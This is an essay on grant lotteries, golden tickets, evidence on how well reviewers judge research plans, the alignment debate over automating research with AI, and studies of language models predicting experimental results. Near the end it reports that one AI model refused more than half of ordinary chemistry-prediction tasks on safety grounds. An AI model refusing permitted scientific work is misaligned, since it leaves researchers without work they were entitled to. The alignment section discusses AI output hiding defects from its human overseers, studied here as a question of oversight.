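The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen the winners of its Explorer Grants, relatively small awards for risky and innovative projects, by lottery since 2013. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) report in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* that it was the first scheme in the world to allocate government research money at random. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, followed in 2022 with its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000.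 Assessors check that each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw selects the winners from those that do. The scheme was heavily oversubscribed, and the academy wanted to save assessors' and applicants' time and reduce unconscious bias. The scheme funds about 27% of some 900 applications per round, according to the grants-software company SmartyGrants.

The Swiss National Science Foundation leaves much less to chance. It introduced a draw for junior fellowships, but only among proposals near the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a method for deciding which proposals are near enough. Their basic model breaks each score into four parts:

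score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + noise

The model uses all the scores to estimate the chance that any one proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each competitor is better. Suppose A has a 70% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, while B has an 80% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is then 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, B's is 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7.

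The funder sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It then compares this line with each proposal's 50% credible interval, a range of ranks that has an even chance of containing the true one. The funder supports proposals whose intervals lie wholly above the line and rejects those whose intervals lie wholly below it. Proposals whose intervals cross the line enter a lottery, unless there is enough money for all of them.

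Heyard and colleagues tried this on 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in the foundation's February 2020 call. Three panels would have needed no draw. In each of the other two, one for medicine and one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, four proposals would have competed by lot for two places, so chance would have decided only 4 of the 32 fellowships. Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked for the foundation, call the 50% interval a political choice that keeps the draws small. The 95% interval more common in statistics would have sent many more proposals into the draw.

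Ranking this way is only slightly more accurate than averaging the scores. In their simulation of ten reviewers and 50 proposals, the typical error in a proposal's rank fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The method's main advantage is that a panel can use it to decide when to stop arguing and hold a draw. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time.

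But a lottery at the end of the process does not reduce the time applicants put into their proposals. A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, therefore holds its lottery first. Applicants submit a summary of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation draws 500 of the eligible summaries. The applicants it draws then write full proposals for peer review (Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*).

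Holding the lottery before the review can save a lot of work for the same quality. Suppose 2,500 people want one of 100 grants. If all of them write proposals and the funder draws the winners from the best-scored 500, the selection intensity is 1.40. If the funder instead draws 500 people first and picks the best 100 of their proposals, the intensity is the same, but 2,000 people don't have to write a proposal. Reviewing all 2,500 proposals and funding the best 100 would raise the intensity to 2.15, but would require five times as many proposals to be written and reviewed.

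### What lotteries have changed so far

Funders have mostly reported results on who applies and who wins. At the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder that adopted a partial lottery in 2017, women submitted one in six approved proposals before the change and one in four afterwards. After four rounds of the British Academy's trial, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the German lottery-first scheme cost less and found that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter.

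These comparisons are between different periods, so other changes may have contributed. The change in winners is also partly arithmetic, because a fair draw gives every group its share of the pool on average. Women's one-in-four share of the Volkswagen Foundation's winners matched their share of the applications. That is good evidence that the old procedure had selected women less often than men, but it does not show which procedure chose better research. The British Academy has promised to analyse the grants' outcomes once its trial is over.

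Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, think that bias in the current system is perhaps the best argument for a lottery. However, a lottery would remove bias only from the final choice among applicants who pass the threshold, so any bias in assessors' decisions about who passes would remain.

Casadevall and Fang also write that experts are "little better than a random selection process" at predicting success. But as with the NIH scores, even a small gain per grant adds up over thousands of awards.

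A common objection to lotteries is that a proposal that barely passed the threshold can win while one that every reviewer thought outstanding loses, because most schemes give every proposal above the threshold the same chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this objection to the simple threshold design. The Swiss method largely avoids this problem. All the intervals in its draw contain the funding line, so they overlap, and no proposal can lose to one whose whole interval lies below its own. But if two proposals' intervals only just touch, a funder could be about 83% sure which is better (assuming bell curves of equal width) and still give them equal chances.

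Lotteries also face a political objection. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, suspects that few agencies use them because staff and politicians find them unpalatable, and recalls that a former head of Australia's medical research council scornfully dismissed the idea. Applicants seem to object less. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in New Zealand and found that only 25% thought a lottery inappropriate for Explorer Grants, although fewer supported it for other kinds of grant, and successful applicants favoured it more than unsuccessful ones.

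A lottery could also provide the random funding needed for a proper test of reviewers' scores. Casadevall and Fang point out that researchers could also use it to measure what a grant does for a scientist. The British Academy makes about 240 awards per round, so a few rounds might be enough to detect a moderate correlation between scores and results, if its assessors record scores and not just whether an application passed. The Swiss draws are too small and cover too narrow a band to help much.

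### Golden tickets

A golden ticket replaces the panel's verdict with one reviewer's judgment rather than a lottery. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment program, where each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round. Unlike a program manager, the reviewer has no further role in the project.

The argument for golden tickets is that averaging reviewers' scores rejects proposals that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) in four sections of a Swiss competition had at least one vote above the funding line, which would make them candidates for a golden ticket.

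A lone high score is useful only if it predicts something that the average does not. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 5. Both average 5.67. If the reviewers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, we should expect the same result from both proposals, because the 9 is probably too high by chance. A funder should prefer the first only if the reviewer who gave the 9 knows something that the others don't, or if divided opinions are a sign that the research could produce unusually valuable results.

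NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes a unit for metascience, the scientific study of how science works. The unit would test golden tickets "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as the agency's acting head, says golden tickets should rescue promising ideas that are too divisive for a committee and attract better reviewers by giving them more independence.

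In October 2026 the NSF said it was establishing an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research, and promised to share the results. It had not yet advertised for someone to lead the office. The agency says the office will expand "what works" and retire what does not, but it may struggle to tell which methods work. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, welcomes the office but points out that there is no widely accepted, rigorous measure of the quality of scientific output.

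### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

The published study of Villum's program used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees saw risk, but did not compare the chosen projects with alternatives. Wang therefore tested the idea on papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, which publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. The main sample contains 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale.

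Wang imagined that the conference could accept a few more papers each year, equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the number it had accepted, and compared five rules for choosing them:

- The panel mean takes the rejected papers with the highest average scores.
- The highest score takes the papers with the best single review.
- Minority support takes the papers with the largest gap between the best and second-best scores, after removing the part of the gap that the panel mean and the number of reviewers predict.
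- Score variance takes the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- The lottery draws from all the rejected papers.

The outcome was each paper's citation percentile after about two years, compared with other submissions from the same year. Higher is better, unlike with NIH percentiles. The table shows results for the largest budget, at which each rule picked 686 papers.

| Rule | Difference from the lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
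|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Selecting by the panel's mean score did better than selecting by minority support by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09), and by up to 12.15 points with other years or a longer citation window. Selecting by score variance also did better than minority support, by 3.02 points. The panel mean's advantage over the lottery was largest, at 10.69 points, under the 1% budget, which had the fewest places.

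Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero. Minority support met this standard when compared with the lottery at the 10% budget but not at 5%, and estimates at the smaller budgets were too imprecise to test. Wang chose the five-point limit after seeing preliminary results, which slightly weakens the claim of equivalence.

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how well the panel mean predicted citations. A gain of 6.63 points is 0.25 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, choosing 686 papers out of 10,625 is a selection intensity of about 1.95, so the validity was about 0.13 (0.25 divided by 1.95). This is low, but choosing by panel mean still clearly beat chance, even among papers the panels had rejected.

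The comparison with the panel mean is somewhat unfair to minority support, because Wang removed the panel mean from that measure to isolate what a lone supporter adds. The minority-support rule therefore gets no credit for choosing papers that the other reviewers also quite liked. A reviewer with only one golden ticket would probably use it on a favorite, so the highest-score rule is closer to what would happen in practice, and it did almost as well as the panel mean.

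However, the highest score's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the panel mean (−1.29 points, interval −3.42 to 1.23). Wang also matched 1,012 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance threshold. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points (interval −2.60 to 2.76). Golden tickets might therefore pick decent papers, but a funder could do at least as well by funding a little further down its existing ranking.

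A partial lottery would not necessarily lose 6.6 points compared with ranking by the mean. Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, including the worst, whereas funders draw from proposals that have passed a threshold or are close to the funding line.

### From conference papers to grant proposals

Rejected papers are easier to study than rejected proposals because the work exists whether or not anyone funds it. But they are an imperfect substitute, because their reviewers can already see the results. If a lone enthusiastic reviewer's insight is mostly about what might be possible, a test on finished papers could miss it.

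The scores also differ from a real ticket because an ICLR reviewer can give high scores to any number of papers, while a reviewer with a single ticket has to choose which proposal deserves it and might draw on knowledge that their scores don't reflect. Some of the scores may also have been recorded after the reviewers' discussion, when a lone supporter could already have backed down or persuaded others.

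Wang found citation data for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The panel mean still did much better than minority support under three different assumptions about the missing papers. Without any assumptions, the data cannot establish that minority support and the lottery are equivalent, because the missing papers could be the ones that lone supporters were right about.

The biggest limitation is the outcome measure, because golden tickets are meant to find rare, transformative work, which barely changes an average of citation percentiles. If one rule picked 100 papers that all ended up at the 60th percentile, and another picked 99 at the 50th and one that founded a new field, the first rule's average would be about 9.5 points higher. Two years is also a short time for an unconventional idea to catch on. Wang accepts that a null result for the average does not rule out an advantage among the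 most exceptional papers.

The NSF could run a more direct test. Reviewers would name the proposals they wanted to use their tickets on, and the agency would fund a random half of them. It would spend the rest of the money on the proposals that came closest to winning on their average scores, and follow both groups. With about 180 projects in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average citations as large as the one Wang found between the panel mean and minority support. It would be much harder to test whether tickets lead to more breakthroughs, which is their purpose. If 1% of ordinary runners-up led to a breakthrough and tickets doubled that rate, the same chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,300 projects in each group, which is more than half of all the competitive awards the NSF made in 2025.

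## Is judging a research direction easier than choosing one?

Panels, program managers and reviewers with golden tickets all select from plans that other people have written. This makes the most sense if a good plan is easier to recognize than to think of. Good proofs and computer programs usually are easier to recognize, because they are easy to check. The only decisive way to check a research direction is to do the research, and no study appears to have properly compared how well people judge directions with how well they choose their own. The nearest evidence suggests that reviewers have some ability to spot flawed plans, but rank sound ones poorly and can badly overrate plans that look good on paper.

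### Where the cheap check comes from

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku as an example. Solving a hard puzzle means trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes each contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Similarly, every step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can quickly check a proof that took years to find. A programmer can also run tests on code without knowing how its author came up with it.

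A funder has no such check when it has to decide, because the research can take years. A reviewer can only read the plan, like a programmer who has to approve code without running it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, generally thinks that evaluation is easier than generation, but accepts that if nobody can safely run the code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

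Checking work can even be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Authors can keep to methods they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever they are given. Checkers could send back anything too obscure to follow, but a funder that did this would keep out good ideas that were merely unfamiliar as well as clever nonsense.

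### Three different judgments

"Judging a plan" can mean at least three things, and grant studies mostly measure one of them.

| Judgment | What the reviewer has to know | What grant studies measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a flawed plan | One fatal flaw | Little, since few studies follow rejected projects |
| Ranking sound plans | How much each would achieve | Most of the evidence, mainly from funded grants |
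| Noticing that a better plan is missing | What nobody has proposed | Nothing |

Rejecting a flawed plan is the part of reviewing most like checking a proof. If a trial needs 400 patients to detect an effect and the applicant plans to recruit 40, a statistician can show the problem in minutes. The limited evidence from grant review is consistent with this. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts' poor scores were more accurate than their top ones.

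Ranking sound plans is hard because reviewers have to forecast both the results and their importance. Among the funded NIH grants that Fang and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores put pairs of grants in the right order only about 54% of the time.

A reviewer has to think of a better plan, or at least suspect that it exists, to notice that it is missing. This is closer to choosing a direction than to judging one. A panel can rank the submitted proposals perfectly and still miss a better plan. Suppose ten proposals are worth between 1 and 6 points, and the panel puts them in the right order. If an eleventh plan that nobody submitted would have been worth 9, the funder loses a third of the value it could have had, yet the panel's scores would still have perfect predictive validity. ARPA-E's directors partly address this problem by setting a technical target before they invite proposals, but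 Goldstein and Kearney could study only the proposals that arrived.

### What a fair test would need

Figures for how well grant scores predict results measure reviewers' ability to judge proposals, but no similar figures exist for researchers' ability to choose directions. A fair test would score both groups on the same outcomes. Some researchers would write plans, and others would pick the ones they thought best from among them. Randomly assigned teams would carry out the chosen plans and a sample of the rest, and experts who didn't know which plans were chosen would rate the results.

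If scores follow a bell curve, the best-scored of five plans is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best-scored of 100 is 2.51 above it. For a judge whose scores have a validity of 0.2, the formula for the gain over a random draw therefore gives 0.23 standard deviations when choosing among five plans and 0.50 when choosing among 100.

An outstanding researcher might produce plans that are, on average, one standard deviation better than those in the pool. To match that researcher, the judge would need a validity of 0.86 when choosing from five plans (1 / 1.16), but only 0.40 when choosing from 100 (1 / 2.51). A mediocre judge can therefore make up for a lack of insight if enough different plans are available, but not if there is only a single plan to approve or refuse.

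### Authors against reviewers

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring both sides on the same outcome, though it used finished papers. In a survey just after the submission deadline for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 1,342 authors with more than one submission ranked their own papers by quality. Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of these papers, by 797 of the authors.

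For each author, they compared the paper the author had ranked highest with the one ranked lowest, and did the same with the reviewers' scores. The table shows average citations.

| Papers grouped by | Accepted, high | Accepted, low | Rejected, high | Rejected, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Reviewers' first scores | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

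Only the gaps in the first row are statistically significant, and Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. But among accepted papers, the whole difference comes from one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a lower final score than the authors' other submissions. Averaged over the 280 authors in this comparison, it adds about 3.5 citations to the high group in the first row and to the low group in the second. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and 11 for the reviewers' final scores. The upper quartiles are also the same whichever way the papers are grouped, at 21 citations for the high group and 15 for the low.

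The 979-citation paper is only one case, though funders hoping for breakthroughs might say it is exactly the kind of paper they want to find. The wider group of successes is less striking. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were some author's first choice, and 14 had the best final score among some author's submissions.

The authors' advantage is more convincing for rejected papers, where their rankings separated the papers by 6 citations and the reviewers' final scores separated them by less than 1 citation. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may take less care over scores once a paper has fallen below the threshold. Authors may also work harder on revising a favorite after a rejection, which would help their prediction come true. Excluding self-citations did not change the results, but this doesn't rule out the extra work.

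*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that for 42.2% of authors, reviewers initially scored the paper the author ranked lowest at least as high as the one the author ranked highest.

These results suggest that people who have done the work know things about it that reviewers can't easily see. But the authors were also judging, with months of extra information, so the results don't show that choosing is easier than judging. Nothing depended on the authors' answers, whereas an applicant seeking money would have a reason to rank the most fundable project first.

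### Forecasting experiments that have not been reported

Grant reviewers have to predict results they haven't seen. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict the results of an experiment that tested 15 ways of motivating people to work at a task, using payments and psychological incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

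Experts made more accurate forecasts than non-experts overall, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments, which is what a funder choosing among proposals would need to do. An expert's citations, academic rank and field were unrelated to accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope also identified a group of non-experts who outperformed the experts on forecasts that had not been used to select the group.

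*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found much the same across 100 projects. The average forecast was quite predictive, although forecasters tended to overestimate the experiments' effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

This supports averaging more than it supports expertise. It seems to conflict with the Danish study in which only close experts' scores predicted results. The subject matter may explain the difference, since most people have some idea of what would make them work harder, while few have any idea which protein is worth studying.

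Predicting an experiment's result is also different from knowing whether the experiment is worth doing. If experts are rightly 95% sure which of two outcomes a study will have, its result carries only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely. Forecasters will therefore look most accurate on the experiments from which they learn least. Nobody asked the forecasters in either study to design better treatments, so neither study compares forecasting with proposing.

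### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested judgments of ideas by having people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All were about new ways of prompting language models.

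The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and rated them from 1 to 10, without knowing where the ideas had come from. Si and colleagues compared these ratings with those that reviewers in an earlier study had given the ideas alone, on the same scale.

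| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, although none of these differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on every measure. A funder relying on the first ratings would have favored the AI ideas without getting better research.

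Within each group, the early and later overall scores were also only weakly correlated, at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few projects, the margin of error is more than 0.4 in either direction, so a useful relationship is still possible. Noise in the ratings also pulls the correlations toward zero. If both sets of average ratings had a reliability of 0.5, their correlation would be only 0.5 even if the quality of the finished projects perfectly matched the quality of the ideas.

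The drop in the AI ideas' scores is stronger and more worrying evidence. A funder can average out random disagreement by adding reviewers, but that doesn't correct a shared tendency to overrate one kind of proposal. A thousand reviewers would probably have preferred the AI ideas with even greater confidence.

The written reviews help explain what went wrong. People who read only the idea often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". People who read the finished paper could see whether the method had worked, and noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and results that might not generalize.

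Reviewers could have found some problems in a few minutes. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another called for comparison with a technique that can't be used on models whose inner workings are hidden. But reviewers who saw only the ideas rarely discussed experimental details. Sometimes a proposal's most exciting feature was also impractical. Six AI ideas included evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluations to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the results.

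The final ratings are also reviewers' opinions, so the study tests whether reviewers agree with later, better-informed reviewers. Researchers spent more time on the human ideas (113 hours, against 94 for the AI ideas), which may have helped the human ideas a little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the ideas of current AI systems, though the finding about the human reviewers is probably less dated.

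The 2026 follow-ups don't settle whether judging a research direction is easier than choosing one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the mix of AI-generated ideas with the mix in published papers. The comparison can help show whether good plans are missing, which a reviewer reading ideas one at a time can't see, but it doesn't test how the ideas turn out.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents developed training methods to reduce failures such as deception in AI models. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance it closed. The best of the agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The experiment compared ideas from different sources on the same scale, but a fair test of whether judging is easier than choosing would also ask experts to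 rank the methods before anyone tried them.

### The dispute in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about this question because some of them plan to hand over much of their work to AI. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI said it believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI. Under this plan, people would gradually shift from doing the research to reviewing what AI systems produce.

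OpenAI's own evidence concerned flaws in finished work. People found 50% more flaws in summaries of a text when a model wrote critical comments on them, even if someone had written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. This is evidence that assisted reviewers can reject bad work, but it has little bearing on whether they can choose between two promising research programs.

Leike, one of the three people who signed the OpenAI statement, later cited evidence from the NeurIPS conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12. Two committees that reviewed the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions, a rate Leike calls incredibly high.

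The committees' agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. According to Su and colleagues, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If so, each committee accepted about 23% of papers, and two committees accepting that share at random would agree on 65% of papers (0.23² + 0.77²). The real committees agreed on about 77%, which is only about a third of the way from 65% to perfect agreement. The comparison of hours is also misleading for research directions, because most of the 1,000 hours go into carrying out an idea and relatively few go into choosing it.

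Leike argues more convincingly that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, someone who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, and human research would be stuck too. This seems right for finished solutions, but a field can recognize a success afterward and still be bad at predicting where the next one will come from. OpenAI's claim is about completed research, so the weak correlations for grant scores do not refute it. They do count against extending the claim to research agendas.

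The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can evaluate even finished work well enough. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he thinks that if he investigated the ordinary purchases around his house, he would find that most have defects he would have paid to avoid but did not know to look for. Manufacturers have no reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. He expects the same to happen when people hand alignment research to AI systems without knowing what to check.

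One commenter replied that delegation only has to produce better results than doing the work yourself, and that someone who can't tell a good refrigerator from a bad one certainly can't build one. This seems a strong reply for manufactured goods. It is weaker for research directions, because a plan takes little effort to write down and much of a good scientist's skill lies in judging which of their own ideas to pursue. The proposer and the reviewer therefore do much the same job, and the proposer usually knows more.

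The experiment by Si and colleagues partly supports Wentworth, because reviewers overlooked important weaknesses until they saw the results. But Wentworth puts the probability that checking is generally easy near zero, and his household examples can't justify that much confidence. He agreed with another commenter that testing the claim is possible but costly. In most of the large studies of grants and papers, reviewers did somewhat better than chance, and even weak judgment can be useful when there are many plans to choose from.

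The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the kind of research (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty, and is easy to evaluate. "Normal science" takes more interpretation, but people can check its conclusions using experiments and mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks they have evaluated it fairly well. In "conceptual" research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about handing empirical alignment research to AI systems than conceptual research, and hopes they could do enough empirical work to improve the evaluation of conceptual work.

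The grant evidence complicates this, because most of it comes from biomedicine, which Carlsmith counts as normal science. Biologists have a good record of working out which results were right, but their panels are poor at ranking fundable proposals. Carlsmith's own definition explains why. Research is conceptual if someone has to evaluate it before any experiment can inform the evaluation. A proposed experiment meets that definition when a funder has to decide on it, however empirical the project will be later. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Carlsmith accepts that normal science also involves conceptual thinking and relies on experiments to correct it, but those experiments happen only after someone has approved the work.

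The distinction still helps because experiments on AI models can be much faster than those on cells or patients. If an idea takes a week to try, a reviewer can ask for the result before committing to a larger program. The first result may be misleading, but the reviewer no longer has to rely on the proposal alone.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They compare the later role of human researchers to that of a funding body that evaluates the output of its grants. They list allocating resources between research directions among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Their evidence is mostly historical. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light.

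The problem with grant scores seems milder, since they mostly look like noisy judgments that are slightly right on average. The overrated AI ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues are a clearer example of systematic error. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that science has progressed despite poor individual judgments because later work corrected them. An NIH institute that funds a bad project loses some money and can fund a different one next year. But if people deploy a dangerous AI system after wrongly accepting research that concluded it was safe, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

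## Can AI systems tell which proposals will succeed?

An AI system that agrees with human reviewers may still be poor at predicting how research will turn out, because these are different skills. Small AI models agree with grant reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agree with each other. The strongest recent models can predict the results of some experiments fairly well before anyone runs them. But no published study appears to have tested whether a current model's scores for grant proposals predict what the projects produce.

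### Agreeing with reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues, whose British data gave the correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, also had six language models score the same 2,267 applications. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. It scored each application ten times under slightly different instructions. The average of those scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. (A rank correlation compares only the order in which two sets of scores put the proposals.)

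This does not mean that the model was as good as a reviewer, because averaged scores are easier to match than single ones. Its correlation with individual reviewers' scores was only 0.19. Correcting for the noise in those scores, by dividing by the square root of a single reviewer's reliability (0.186 / √0.242 ≈ 0.38), gives a correlation of about 0.38 with the judgment that reviewers share. The equivalent figure for a single reviewer is 0.49.

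It could still be useful as an extra reviewer. If its mistakes are unrelated to the human reviewers', adding it to a group of three would bring a little over half the benefit of adding a fourth person, at almost no cost.

Current models would probably do better than the ones Thelwall and colleagues tested. The funder kept the proposals in a secure system with no internet access, so the team had to use models small enough to run there, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The models' input also included only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while reviewers had the full application.

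Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, got similar results with 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest correlation was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. It came from Gemma when it was given only the titles and summaries. Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24 when it was given the full text, but with so few applications the difference could be due to chance.

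The Swedish applications also show why agreement with reviewers is the wrong goal. In a 1997 study of these applications, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that matched those reviewers perfectly would have reproduced their bias and predicted success exactly as well as they did. A model that agrees with reviewers only loosely might predict success better or worse than they do, and we can't tell which from its agreement with them.

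### Has the model already seen the answer?

It is hard to test whether a language model can predict research outcomes, because its training data include much of the published literature and may already contain the results. A model that has memorized the answers to a fifth of a set of two-way questions and guesses the rest will get about 60% right, even if it has no ability to predict.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. Models and 171 neuroscientists were shown two versions of a journal abstract, one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. To check whether the models had memorized the abstracts, Luo and colleagues looked for passages that the models predicted much better than an ordinary compression program did. They found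 no sign of memorization.

However, scientists write an abstract's background section after they know the result, so it may contain clues that a grant proposal would not. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at this test. These models may have relied on statistical patterns that have little to do with how a scientist would reason about an experiment.

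A stricter test uses only research that appeared after the model's training data ends. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and tested whether a model could tell which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than its training data. The model could search the literature, but only for papers from before its training data ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time.

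Wen and colleagues report that models without this training did no better than guessing, at around 50%. But the researchers asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and marked inconsistent answers wrong. A model that answered at random each time would score 25% under that rule, so these models may have had some ability to tell which idea would succeed.

The trained system also beat groups of five experts on 45 pairs, by 64.4% to 48.9%. That difference, 29 correct answers against 22, could be due to chance. On 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but never published, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. Testing on unpublished work is the best protection against memorization, and the lower accuracy suggests that such work may be harder to predict.

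Evidence of a paper's citations is harder to keep out of a model's training data, because popular papers are mentioned all over the internet. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give higher ratings to papers that later drew more citations. They tested it on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published, and kept all of these out of their own training data. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with citations. The correlation was 0.78 for the 1,000 most cited papers, but an editor could not identify that group in advance.

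Some of these papers may have been in the underlying model's original training data. For 218 papers that became public after that data ended, the correlation was 0.65, but Rasool and colleagues do not regard this as a test of true forecasting. Their comparison with people also looks unreliable. They report a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' ratings and citations among the top 1,000 papers. But the average rating was 5.3 for the most cited tenth of these papers and 5.1 for the least cited tenth, a much smaller gap than a correlation of 0.49 should produce.

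### What recent models can predict

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested twelve recent models on laboratory experiments. In a typical task, an AI agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. The agents had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details from the tasks, monitored the searches and told agents to stop if they came across the source study. They also included 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments.

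On the 100 public tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average rank correlation with the real results, at 0.48, although it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all of them and averaged up to 0.43. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order. (Tu and colleagues chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, so the averages would be different on a random sample of experiments.)

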